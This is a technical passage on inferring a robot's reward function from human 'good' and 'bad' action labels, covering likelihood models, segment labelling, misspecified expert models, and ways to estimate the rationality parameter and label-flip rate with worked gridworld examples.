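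Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, keep the ties and change the likelihood. Their users watched a battle in a strategy game and could mark any available action in any state as good or bad. The model assumes the user has in mind a set of equally good actions, and scores a policy by the total probability it gives to the set, however that probability is divided among the actions. For the carpet worth −0.09, the total for C and T is 0.81 at α = 10 and nearly 1 at α = 100. Multiplying the probabilities of the two actions, as Cui and Niekum do, gives 0.16 and 0.25.

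Users seldom mark the whole set, and Judah and colleagues warn against assuming that they have. A learner that did so would try to avoid unmarked actions that are just as good as the marked ones. Their model instead gives each unmarked action some chance of belonging to the set. If that chance is ½ and the labels contain no mistakes, the likelihood for one state is

½ × [1 + π(marked good) − π(marked bad)]

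where π(marked good) is the total probability that the policy gives to the actions marked good. They used this to learn a policy directly, but we can put the softmax probabilities of each candidate reward in place of π. After "T is good" and "C is bad", R2 then has a posterior of 0.50, compared with 0.67 from the product. The formula is more cautious because it leaves open what the user thinks of W.

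Ten people used the system. In a follow-up simulation with one user's data, an agent given half of that user's 33 labels scored 88 after 20 practice battles, while an agent that learned from practice alone still scored −79 after 100. The result shows that good and bad marks from ordinary users can be useful under a model that allows ties, though the study does not compare this model with the product of p and 1 − p.

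#### A likelihood that gives every optimal action full credit

It is also possible to keep the exponential and drop the competition between actions. The formula below is an original derivation, not a published likelihood, and it comes without experiments. It makes two demands. Every optimal action must have a probability of 1 of being good, and for other actions the probability must fall exponentially with the value they lose. Together these give

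g(s,a) = exp(α × [Q(s,a) − max_b Q(s,b)])

with 1 − g(s,a) for a bad label. The difference in the brackets is never above zero, so g always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no normaliser. It equals p(s,a) divided by the largest softmax probability in the state, so a program that already computes p needs only one more line. The values of g in a state can add up to more than one, as they should when several actions can be good.

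| Candidate reward, α = 10 | g(S,C) | g(S,T) | g(S,W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, carpet harmless | 1 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| R2, carpet to be avoided | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.482 |
| R3, flat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carpet worth −0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.482 |

As α grows, g approaches 1 for optimal actions and 0 for all others, which recovers the strict rule. This matches the limit in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where a highly rational person's choice becomes a constraint that no other option has a higher reward, and tied options satisfy this constraint. In contrast, the softmax probability of an optimal action approaches one divided by the number of optimal actions.

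If R1, R2 and R3 each have a prior probability of one third, "T is good" now changes their probabilities to 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. Adding "C is bad" leaves only R2, because C is optimal under R1 and R3. The flat reward gives every good label a probability of 1, so good labels can never count against it, but a single bad label eliminates it. A user who collects only good labels would have to exclude the flat reward through the prior.

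The drawback of g is that it assigns zero probability to a bad label on an optimal action. A single such label, given by mistake, would permanently rule out the true reward, so g is usable only with an explicit allowance for mistaken labels. The softmax tolerates these mistakes better, partly because of the same flaw that makes it mishandle ties.

The right formula depends on where a label came from. The formula p describes an expert performing the task and picking an action, while g more closely describes an expert judging an action that the robot picked. A project with both kinds of data can use p for the demonstrations and g for the critiques, and multiply all the factors together.

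### When only one step of a bad segment is wrong

Another weakness of the product likelihood is that it treats every action in a bad segment as non-optimal, even though the expert may mean only that something in the segment went wrong.

Suppose a robot takes three steps, and under the true reward their softmax probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. Only the last step is a mistake, but the expert marks all three as one bad segment. The probability that all three are bad is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The probability that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.96, about a hundred times as large.

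The consequences are clearer in comparison with the flat reward, which in a world with four actions gives every step a probability of 0.25.

| How the expert's marks enter the likelihood | True reward | Flat reward | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad segment, all three actions bad | 0.0095 | 0.42 | Flat, by 44 to 1 |
| One bad segment, at least one action bad | 0.96 | 0.98 | Flat, by 1.03 to 1 |
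| Good, good, bad | 0.77 | 0.047 | True, by 16 to 1 |

Treating every action in a bad segment as bad turns a slightly careless critique into strong evidence against the true reward. Assuming only that at least one action is bad avoids this, but the label then gives the learner almost no information. Splitting the segment in the right place gives the learner useful evidence, but requires one division point.

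#### Published versions of "at least one is bad"

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use the at-least-one rule to learn which states and actions are unsafe. Their evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The probability of a safe label is the product of the steps' probabilities of being safe, and the probability of an unsafe label is one minus that product. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) applies a similar rule to stretches of behaviour: a trajectory is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe stretch. This allows for faults that lie in a combination of steps, which is unnecessary for the Q-value likelihood because it defines optimality for a single action in a single state.

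Chirra and colleagues write down the at-least-one likelihood but do not train with it, because over a long segment the product of the safe probabilities shrinks to nearly zero, which makes training unstable. They replace one minus that product with the product of each step's probability of being unsafe, which is the all-bad rule. They prove that the resulting loss (minus the logarithm of the probability) is an upper bound on the original loss, but the bound can be very loose. In the three-step example, the loss is 4.7 under the all-bad rule and 0.04 under the at-least-one rule.

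With plenty of data, the substitute estimates the probability that a step is safe as the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. A safe step that appears in ten safe segments and thirty unsafe ones gets 0.25, so the learner wrongly classes it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that the only possible errors are safe steps classed as unsafe, and that only segments of length one are guaranteed to be free of them.

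This is tolerable for their purpose, since a robot that obeys an exaggerated list of dangers also avoids the real ones. Reward inference has no such safe direction of error, because a learner that treats an optimal action as bad lowers the probability of the true reward and may send the robot towards something worse. The averaging also needs far more data than a few critiques provide. Their own method made about 1,950 queries in their comparison of ways to choose trajectories.

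Their choice of segment length is informative too. In seven of their test environments the evaluator labelled whole episodes, and the agents mostly learned to behave safely. In tasks with small obstacles they labelled single steps, because the contacts were very brief. They did the same in a driving simulator, where an untrained car behaved so unsafely that every long segment would have received the same label. A robot at the start of learning a task may be in a similar position, with mistakes in nearly every stretch of its behaviour. (A script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels, so these results say nothing about how people place segment boundaries.)

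The at-least-one rule also performs badly on long sequences in speech recognition. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained systems to locate speech sounds in recordings, given only which sounds occurred in each recording. The system that used the at-least-one formula had an error rate of 91.5%, compared with 40.7% for a system that used only the highest-scoring moment for each sound. In one recording, the failed system gave a sound a probability of about 0.02 at each of 130 moments. The formula combined these into a 93% chance that the sound occurred somewhere, so training did almost nothing more to locate it. Wang and colleagues also blame the assumption that neighbouring moments are independent.

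Bad segments have the same difficulty. If a reward gives each of a segment's eight actions a softmax probability of 0.9, a bad label on the segment ought to count heavily against that reward, but the at-least-one rule gives the label a probability of 0.57. With thirty such actions the probability is 0.96, so the label hardly counts against the reward.

If we use only the worst step, as the better speech system did, a bad segment has probability 1 − min p. In the three-step example, this is 0.95 under the true reward and 0.75 under the flat one, so the bad label correctly favours the true reward. But the method isn't reliable in general, because Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that it failed when they used it to find errors in chains of reasoning.

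### How a labeller should cut segments

Under Cui and Niekum's likelihood, a bad segment should contain only wrong actions, even if that makes it a single step long. The labeller should start it at the first wrong action and end it just before the robot next takes the best action available from its current state. Recovery from a mistake counts as good, so under R2 the robot's move from the carpet to the goal gets a good label. Short bad segments need more division points, up to two for each isolated mistake.

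If the labeller can see that a stretch went wrong but not where, it is usually best to leave the stretch unlabelled, because an unlabelled step cannot distort the product. When such stretches are too valuable to discard, the program can give them the at-least-one factor, 1 − Πp, and keep the ordinary factors for the rest. The labeller should then limit each stretch to two or three steps.

Good segments need the same care, although a carelessly marked good segment does not always do more harm than a carelessly marked bad one. If the expert had marked all three steps of the example as good, the true reward would still be ahead of the flat one by 2.6 to 1, because the two correct labels outweigh the wrong one. If the last step had been a more serious mistake, such as an action with a softmax probability of 0.0002, the flat reward would be ahead by 96 to 1.

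When several actions are equally good, the wording of the question can affect the label. If experts are asked "Is this what you would have done?", one who prefers to go up first may mark an equally good move to the right as bad. The answer to "Could the robot have done anything better here?" depends instead on whether the action is in O(s), which is what the label is supposed to mean.

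## Checking whether the expert fits the assumptions

A careful expert can still mislead the learner by labelling actions in a different sense from the one used in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert maximises total reward and follows a stationary policy, which doesn't change with time or earlier events. Cui and Niekum add the assumption that the policy is optimal under some reward, so every action marked good is optimal and every action marked bad is suboptimal.

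The method also requires that the true reward be among the candidates, and that the expert and the learner assume the same dynamics and discount factor. The expert must use "good" to mean optimal, not merely acceptable.

| Assumption | What breaks it | How the break shows in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The expert maximises total reward | Habit, short-sighted planning, trying things out | The same inferior action keeps getting good labels |
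| The policy is stationary | Learning, tiredness, a change of mind | Early and late labels for one pair disagree |
| "Good" means optimal | A lenient expert | Pointless waits and detours get good labels |
| The true reward is a candidate | A missing feature, a reward that depends on history | Wrong predictions cluster in certain places, or one pair's labels depend on what came before |
| Shared dynamics and discount | Mistaken beliefs about the robot, impatience | Labels agree with each other, but one feature seems to have different values in different places |

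### A noisy chooser or a perfect judge

Cui and Niekum describe the expert differently in their text and their formula. In the text, the expert's policy is optimal and noise may corrupt the labels, so the expert knows the right answer and the mistakes occur in labelling. The formula fits an expert who performs the task and sometimes picks a worse action, especially when little is at stake. Labelling errors don't follow this pattern, because a disastrous action is as easy to mislabel as a slightly slow one.

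Asking the expert to label the same route more than once can help distinguish labels drawn at random from the softmax from those of a perfect judge who rarely slips. Under R1 at α = 10, going round by the tiles (T) has a softmax probability of 0.235. If the expert labelled T good with that probability, independently each time, two labels would disagree 36% of the time (2 × 0.235 × 0.765). A judge who rarely slips would mark T as bad nearly every time.

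The mismatch can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the carpet's reward is −0.09, so that crossing it (C) ties with T. The robot shows C three times and T once, and the expert correctly marks all four as good. With the goal's reward fixed at 1 and α = 10, the carpet reward that makes these labels most probable is about 0.006. With one label for each action, it would be exactly −0.09. The formula counts the three good labels on C as evidence that the expert prefers C, although the robot determined how often each action appeared. Keeping one factor per state-action pair removes this error.

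A lenient expert causes more serious trouble. Suppose R1 is true and the owner calls an action good whenever it gives up less than 0.1 in value. All three actions at the start cell are then labelled good, because going round and waiting each lose only 0.081. Three good labels have a likelihood of 0.029 under R1 and 0.037 under the flat reward, which puts the flat reward slightly ahead. The learner concludes that nothing the robot does matters, when the owner meant that any of these three actions would do. It becomes more certain of this as α, its trust in the expert, increases. At α = 100 the flat reward is ahead by about 400,000 to 1.

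### How people depart from the softmax

The softmax allows for mistakes, but it treats each one as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. A softmax model given the game's reward predicted each player's next action no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Players who returned to the same situation often repeated the same poor action, while the model kept predicting the better one.

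Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential to whole policies, so an action seen early in a game changes the predictions for later ones. Within a single game of less than three minutes, it predicted people nearly as well as a model trained on many other human games. They did not infer rewards, but they conclude that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the reward from behaviour. Some players may have cared about things other than the score, which would make the softmax look worse than it is.

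Habits make the learner overconfident. Suppose R1 is true and the owner always goes round by the tiles out of habit. One demonstration of T favours R2 over R1 by 2.9 to 1. If the learner treats four demonstrations as independent, the odds become 67 to 1, but if all four come from one habit, the learner should give them little more weight than a single demonstration.

People also plan in ways that the softmax leaves out. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated experts with several kinds of irrationality. They compared a learner that had the correct model of the expert with one that always assumed a softmax. Wrongly assuming a softmax harmed the learner's inferences far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. In one grid, a short-sighted expert went to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond its planning horizon. The softmax learner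 took this as evidence that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) studies experts who plan in chunks. For example, a taxi driver may reach a landmark by first driving to a familiar place next to it, such as the driver's workplace. In the paper's simulation, a driver worked in a five-by-five grid where up to five cells could be entered without penalty, and the learner had to infer which cells these were from about 6.7 million possible rewards. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigned the true reward a lower probability as it saw more trips. When the learner was given only the possible kinds of chunk, modelling them raised the true reward's probability from under 0.03 to 0.55.

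Stationarity is doubtful for other reasons. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that feedback depends on the person and the setting, and that it changes during the interaction as users learn about the system or lose energy and motivation. This is a position paper without experiments, but critiques seem especially exposed to the problem because an expert who watches the robot improve may start to mark as bad behaviour they would have accepted in the first session.

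*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges criticism of the softmax but describes it as widely used and helpful in practice. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two experts that broke its assumptions. One was a program that stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still recovered better rewards and policies than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. However, both experts were close to optimal, and neither had human habits.

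### Showing is different from doing

Someone who knows that a learner is watching may deliberately act inefficiently. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to move through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned one if a partner who saw their moves could work out which goal it was. The second group chose routes that distinguished the goal from its neighbours on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

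A second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. People who were showing the task wandered across several safe colours and looped back over them, revisiting a square 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those who were not. A stationary, reward-maximising expert has no reason to loop over tiles worth zero, so a learner that assumes such an expert could conclude that the tiles are valuable.

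A standard algorithm learned the true rewards better from people who were showing how to do the task than from people who were simply doing it. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted every tile except the goal to a reward of zero or less, so the algorithm could not attribute a demonstrator's loops to positive rewards on those tiles. A Bayesian learner whose prior allows positive rewards everywhere could make that mistake. When someone provides demonstrations as well as critiques, it is worth asking them to do the task as they normally would, or else choosing a prior that rules out the misleading explanation.

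A critique is always a kind of teaching, although Ho and colleagues did not study labels. An expert might label a harmless step towards the carpet as bad to warn about what comes next. The likelihood would then treat the step itself as a mistake.

### Rewards that depend on history

Each candidate reward function in this method gives a state the same number, whatever happened earlier. Many ordinary tasks don't fit this assumption. A robot that fetches coffee should head for the machine when its hands are empty and for the office once it has a cup. If the state records only the robot's position, the same move in the same corridor can be right or wrong depending on whether the robot has the cup, which the state leaves out.

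Suppose the corridor allows two moves, left towards the machine and right towards the office. The expert marks left as good and right as bad before the robot has coffee, and gives the opposite labels afterwards. If left has softmax probability p, the four labels have a likelihood of p²(1 − p)², which is highest at p = ½. A flat reward gives this same probability, so the learner infers from correct labels that neither move matters. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments with memoryless methods on such tasks, the agent often earned no reward.

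Topper and colleagues replace the reward function with a reward machine, a small set of memory states that change as events occur and determine the reward. Each demonstrated action then comes with the events that preceded it. For any candidate machine, they combine its memory state with the robot's position and apply the usual Q-values and softmax to the combined state.

| Task | Noisy expert's average reward | Learned policy's average reward |
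|---|---|---|
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Take coffee to the office | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner matched or beat the expert in all three grids, but it was given the number of memory states, the possible reward values, and between 100 and 1,000 episodes, far more than a person would critique. When the user can guess what the expert is keeping track of, adding it to the state by hand is easier. For example, a yes-or-no entry for "has coffee" doubles the number of states and makes the labels consistent again.

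### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

An expert can also judge perfectly but from false beliefs about the environment. Suppose the carpet is harmless, but the owner thinks it slows the robot so much that crossing takes four steps. Crossing then seems worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, less than the 0.729 for going round, so the owner marks T as good and C as bad. As before, these two labels make R2 the most probable reward, so the learner wrongly concludes that the owner dislikes the carpet.

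In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumes the players are skilled is likely to infer that the pad is closer to the crash sites than it really is.

Critiques offer some protection here, because the expert sees what the robot's actions lead to. But to label an action, the expert also has to compare it with alternatives they can only imagine. For example, an owner who watches the robot go round doesn't see how quickly it could have crossed.

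### What the theorems say about a wrong expert model

How much a wrong model of the expert matters depends on how it is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove exact conditions for tolerating a wrong model, assuming the learner knows all of the expert's choice probabilities. If the learner assumes a softmax, the reward it infers has the right optimal policies whenever the expert might take any action but is most likely to take the optimal ones in each state. The expert's noise need not be exponential or have the same shape in every state. A wrong α is the only error in the softmax model that still lets the inferred reward rank every policy correctly.

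The guarantee fails when the expert's most common choice is a mistake, as happens with a bad habit. It can also fail when the expert allows for future slips. For example, a person who might slip may avoid the shortest path along a cliff edge, although a perfect walker should take it. The strict rule assumes that the expert takes only optimal actions, so it allows for no errors at all. This is a good argument for using the softmax instead, but the theorem is about an expert's choices and does not automatically apply to labels.

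Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are worse. Skalse and Abate first showed that these errors can change which policies are optimal under the inferred reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that even a small error isn't guaranteed to do little harm, contrary to their earlier guess. It measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. However small the error in the discount factor, no upper bound below 0.5 on this difference holds for every reward.

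Potential-based shaping explains how such a small error can have such a large effect. At a discount of 0.9, the learner can give one cell a potential of 1,000 without changing any prediction. If the true discount is 0.89, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each arrival at that cell adds a net reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, far more than a goal worth 1. The same paper points out that restricting the candidate rewards might exclude such cases, provided the true reward remains a candidate. One such restriction is to use a weighted sum of a few features, but the user has to check that it excludes them.

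Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They confirm that when actions are continuous, a tiny, deliberately placed change in the expert's behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But they also prove that, under two conditions, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the divergence between the expert's real and assumed choice probabilities. A better model of the expert therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error. The conditions are that only one reward fits best, and that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards strongly enough as the reward's parameters change.

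Both conditions are hard to meet. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. The limit can also be too loose to help. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.9 for the learner and 0.8 for the expert, Hong and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 30 on the divergence. Even a learner that chose actions uniformly at random would have a divergence of at most 1.1.

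Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grids and in the spacecraft game, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed expert came closer to the real one, including when the real one was a model of the ten human players. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Cui and Niekum's grids have up to 48 unknown weights, so a wrong reward could more easily fit the demonstrations.

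*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. It shows that if the learner assumes nothing about the expert's rationality, so that the planner can be anything, any reward can explain any behaviour. A robot's owner who goes round the carpet may dislike carpets and plan well, or like carpets and always do the opposite of what is best. Without further assumptions, any policy the learner follows could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

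Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the person cares about nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. The softmax is one such assumption. It rules out a person who always does the opposite of what is best, but no amount of observed behaviour could show that the expert isn't such a person.

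### Checks to run

The easiest check is to show the expert about twenty state-action pairs a second time, in different trajectories and on another day, and count how many labels change. If hardly any do, the expert labels consistently and each pair should count once. If many do, sorting the disagreements usually helps to identify the cause. Labels that change between early and late sessions suggest learning or tiredness. Labels that depend on what the robot did just before suggest that the state leaves out some relevant history, and labels that differ between people suggest that their rewards differ. Disagreements with no pattern are more likely to be random mistakes, which the likelihood should allow for.

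The user can check what the expert means by "good" by including a trajectory with an obvious fault, such as one where the robot stops for no reason before continuing to the goal. If the expert labels it good, they are judging whether the behaviour is acceptable. It is then better to reword the question and collect new labels than to adjust α, because a higher α increases the damage from lenient labels.

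Held-out labels test the whole model at once. The user sets aside some labels, fits the posterior to the rest, and predicts each missing label by averaging p(s,a) over the posterior. Each prediction can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. It is best to set aside all the labels for some states, since repeated labels for one state-action pair would otherwise appear in both the fitted and held-out sets. Two simple baselines are the flat reward's predictions and the overall share of good labels. In the carpet room, after "T is good" and "C is bad", the model gives "W is bad" a probability of 0.68, while the flat reward gives it 0.67. A single label on waiting therefore couldn't show whether the model had learned anything, and a useful test needs dozens of labels.

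A model can beat a baseline and still describe the expert poorly. Cundy and Filan tested their method on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia page to another in search of a target. From a player's first clicks, the learner had to tell the real target from a random page that was equally far away. The standard model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but a model that let players head for familiar pages before the target was right 66% of the time. Without those familiar pages, changing the softmax parameter α had almost no effect on how well the model fitted the training games. When no value of α improves the fit much, the user should suspect that the model of the expert is wrong.

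Mistaken beliefs about the robot are harder to detect, because the labels they produce can be consistent. One way to check is to fit the reward separately to labels from different parts of the environment. If the inferred penalty for carpet is small where the detour is long and large where it is short, the expert may have the wrong idea of how the robot moves, or a different discount factor. Asking the expert how long they think each route takes can also help.

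A narrow posterior is no evidence that the assumptions hold, as the taxi driver example showed, and good predictions in the original environment can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same labels there. The user can change the environment so that the remaining explanations predict different labels. For the owner who thinks carpet is slow, the user could add tiles to the detour until even the owner would expect it to take longer than crossing the carpet. If the owner then marks crossing as good, speed was probably the reason for the earlier labels, but if the owner still marks it as bad, dislike of the carpet becomes the better explanation.

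## Setting the confidence parameter and allowing for wrong labels

Even an expert who meets every assumption will sometimes press the wrong button. The confidence parameter α affects how much such mistakes distort the posterior. At α = 0 every action has the same softmax probability under every reward, so labels can't change the posterior. As α rises, smaller differences in Q-value count as evidence, and the model assigns mistakes a lower probability.

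α determines how much worse one of two actions must be before the softmax favours the better one by ten to one. This gap is ln 10 / α, which is 0.23 at α = 10 and 0.0115 at α = 200. In the carpet room, these gaps can be judged against the goal's reward of 1. Labels depend only on α times the reward, so there is no right α until the user fixes the reward scale, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. An α taken from another project is useless without that project's reward scale.

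Suppose R1 is true, so the carpet is harmless, and the owner marks crossing it (C) as bad by mistake.

| α | "C is bad" under R1 | Under R2 | Under R3 | Odds of R2 over R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.471 | 0.9998 | 0.667 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.667 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.0000002 | 1 | 0.667 | 5.4 million to 1 |

Correct labels undo this slowly. If the owner then marks C as good, R2 is effectively ruled out at α = 200, but the flat reward R3 is still favoured over R1 by 1.2 million to 1. A good label in a state with three actions can favour R1 over the flat reward by at most 3 to 1, so it takes fourteen correct good labels to outweigh one wrong label.

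### A flip rate

A better remedy is to model the slip itself. Suppose the expert reaches a verdict as before, but with probability e records the opposite one. A recorded good label is then either a good verdict recorded correctly or a bad verdict flipped:

P(label is good) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

P(label is bad) = (1 − e)(1 − p) + ep

Both probabilities stay between e and 1 − e for any reward and any α. At e = 0.1, no single label can change the odds between two rewards by more than a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. At α = 200, the mistaken label on C now favours R2 over R1 by 9 to 1 instead of 5.4 million to 1. Three correct "good" labels on C are then enough to make R1 more probable than R2 again, with a posterior of 0.69.

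Lowering α also limits the damage from a wrong label, but it weakens correct labels too. Suppose R2 is true and the owner marks C as good by mistake. At α = 10 this label favours R1 over R2 by 2,800 to 1, because the softmax makes small errors of judgement plausible but large ones very unlikely. Without a flip rate, α has to fall to about 3 to bring those odds down to 9 to 1, and a correct good label on going round (T) then favours R2 by only 1.7 to 1. With α = 200 and a flip rate of e = 0.1, the mistaken label favours R1 by 9 to 1 and the correct label favours R2 by the same odds.

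*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) raises the same concern about simulated experts. Its noise mostly flips comparisons between options of similar value, and the paper notes that this may underestimate human errors such as mis-clicks. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adds flips as a separate step after a softmax-type model of choice, with a probability that depends on the options being compared. Griffith and colleagues' 2013 method for learning from right-or-wrong labels already included the probability that a label is correct. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), this helped it outperform other methods on simulated feedback. A later study confirmed the approach with human trainers.

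The flip rate also makes it possible to use g, the likelihood that gives every optimal action full credit. When g replaces p, with α = 200 and e = 0.1, R1 is ahead of both R2 and R3 by 9 to 1 after the mistaken label "C is bad" and then the correct labels "C is good" and "T is bad".

Some experts make one kind of labelling error more often than the other, such as marking bad steps as good. The model can then use separate flip rates for good and bad labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which corrects for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, does this and estimates both rates from a held-out set balanced between positive and negative labels.

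A flip rate e should stay below ½. In a state with two actions, swapping their Q-values and replacing e with 1 − e gives the same label probabilities, so the learner can't tell from the labels whether an expert is reliable or wants the opposite and is nearly always wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) included simulated trainers who were right only 20% of the time, and points out that if the learner knows a trainer is always wrong, that trainer is as helpful as one who is always right. But its agents played Pac-Man and could also learn from the game's rewards, which aren't available in inverse reinforcement learning.

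### The 2018 noise experiment

Cui and Niekum tested noisy labels in 100 eight-by-eight gridworlds, with 16 features and trajectories of up to eight steps. They measured policy loss, which is how much lower the learned policy's value is than the optimal policy's under the true reward. With α at 100, they compared labels with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% noise. They then kept the noise at 40% and compared α values of 10, 20, 50 and 100. Noise affected the results, and lowering α at 40% noise improved them.

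A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a label that is never wrong. Even if the model uses the correct flip rate, one such label can shift the odds by at most a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A model with α = 100 and no flip rate treats many of these labels as nearly conclusive, so it isn't surprising that a lower α helped. The experiment did not include a flip rate, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped.

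They set α to 200 in their main experiments, which suited a perfect simulated expert and helped the sampler converge within 12,000 samples, but those results don't justify using the same value with people. For noisy data, they suggest adjusting α for each state-action pair according to how well its label agrees with the other demonstrations.

### The cost of misjudging the expert

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how using the wrong α affects reward learning. In gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or stopped the robot partway. One learner always used α = 1, one was given the true value, and one estimated it from a calibration phase in which the person gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards. The calibrated learner did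 about as well as the one given the true value, and much better than the one using α = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating α did far more harm than underestimating it.

They explain this by proving that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed α rises. They also argue that a low α is safe with a perfect expert, because no other candidate is then more likely than the true reward at any α. The proof of this second claim omits the normalising sum, and the carpet room is a counterexample. If R1 is true and the expert correctly marks C as good, then at α = 10 the label has a probability of 0.529 under R1 but 0.716 under doubled R1.

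Underestimating α is generally safer than overestimating it, but with bad labels it has another drawback that Ghosal and colleagues did not study. A low α can turn correct bad labels on small errors into evidence for the wrong reward, as happened with the bad label on waiting at α = 10.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with demonstrations. They simulated experts at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained a learner on each expert's demonstrations under each of the four assumed levels. With little data, the learner did best when the assumed level was below the expert's true level. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on how close the two levels were, though a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

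Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong α does not change the ranking of policies offers little protection here, because it assumes the learner knows every choice probability. A few labels, some of them wrong, are not enough to determine those probabilities. The learner also can't rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong α if the user has fixed the reward's scale.

### Ways to estimate α and e

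Many projects still treat α as known instead of estimating it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common convention and leaves estimating α to future work.

The user can choose α by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. Without a flip rate, a single wrong label can determine which value is chosen. For example, if the held-out set includes the mistaken label "C is bad" and the learner has correctly settled on R1, the label's log probability is −0.75 at α = 10 and −15.5 at α = 200.

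Having the expert label some pairs twice gives a rough estimate of e. If the expert's verdicts are firm and slips are independent, the two labels for a pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% at e = 0.1. Four disagreements among twenty repeated pairs suggest an e of about 0.11, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.32. A mistake that the expert makes both times doesn't show up in this count.

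Ghosal and colleagues' method of calibrating with a known reward also works for critiques. The user tells the expert what the goal and the carpet are worth, collects labels, and finds the α and e that make those labels most probable. In their study with seven people, calibration helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery, but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. They admit that it may be hard to get people to adopt an invented reward. People may also label more carefully when they know the answer.

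Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a gamma prior on the confidence parameter α and sampled α together with the reward. In random environments and mazes, the resulting policies beat the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Their prior, Gamma(1, 1), has a mean of 1 and puts the probability of a value above 10 at about 1 in 22,000. Long demonstrations can overcome such a prior, but a few dozen labels may not, so a project that uses good and bad labels needs a wider prior. Estimating α and the reward together also requires fixing the reward's scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same difficulty in competitive games.

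**By expectation maximisation.** This method alternates between estimating how reliable each label is and re-estimating the reward. For the flip rate it is short. Write q for the probability of a label before flips, which is p for a good label and 1 − p for a bad one. The probability that the expert flipped this label is

e(1 − q) / [(1 − e)q + e(1 − q)]

The average of this over all the labels is the new e. For example, if the current reward fits nineteen labels perfectly and completely contradicts one, the new e is 1/20, or 0.05. The program then refits the reward with that value and repeats both steps until neither the reward nor e changes.

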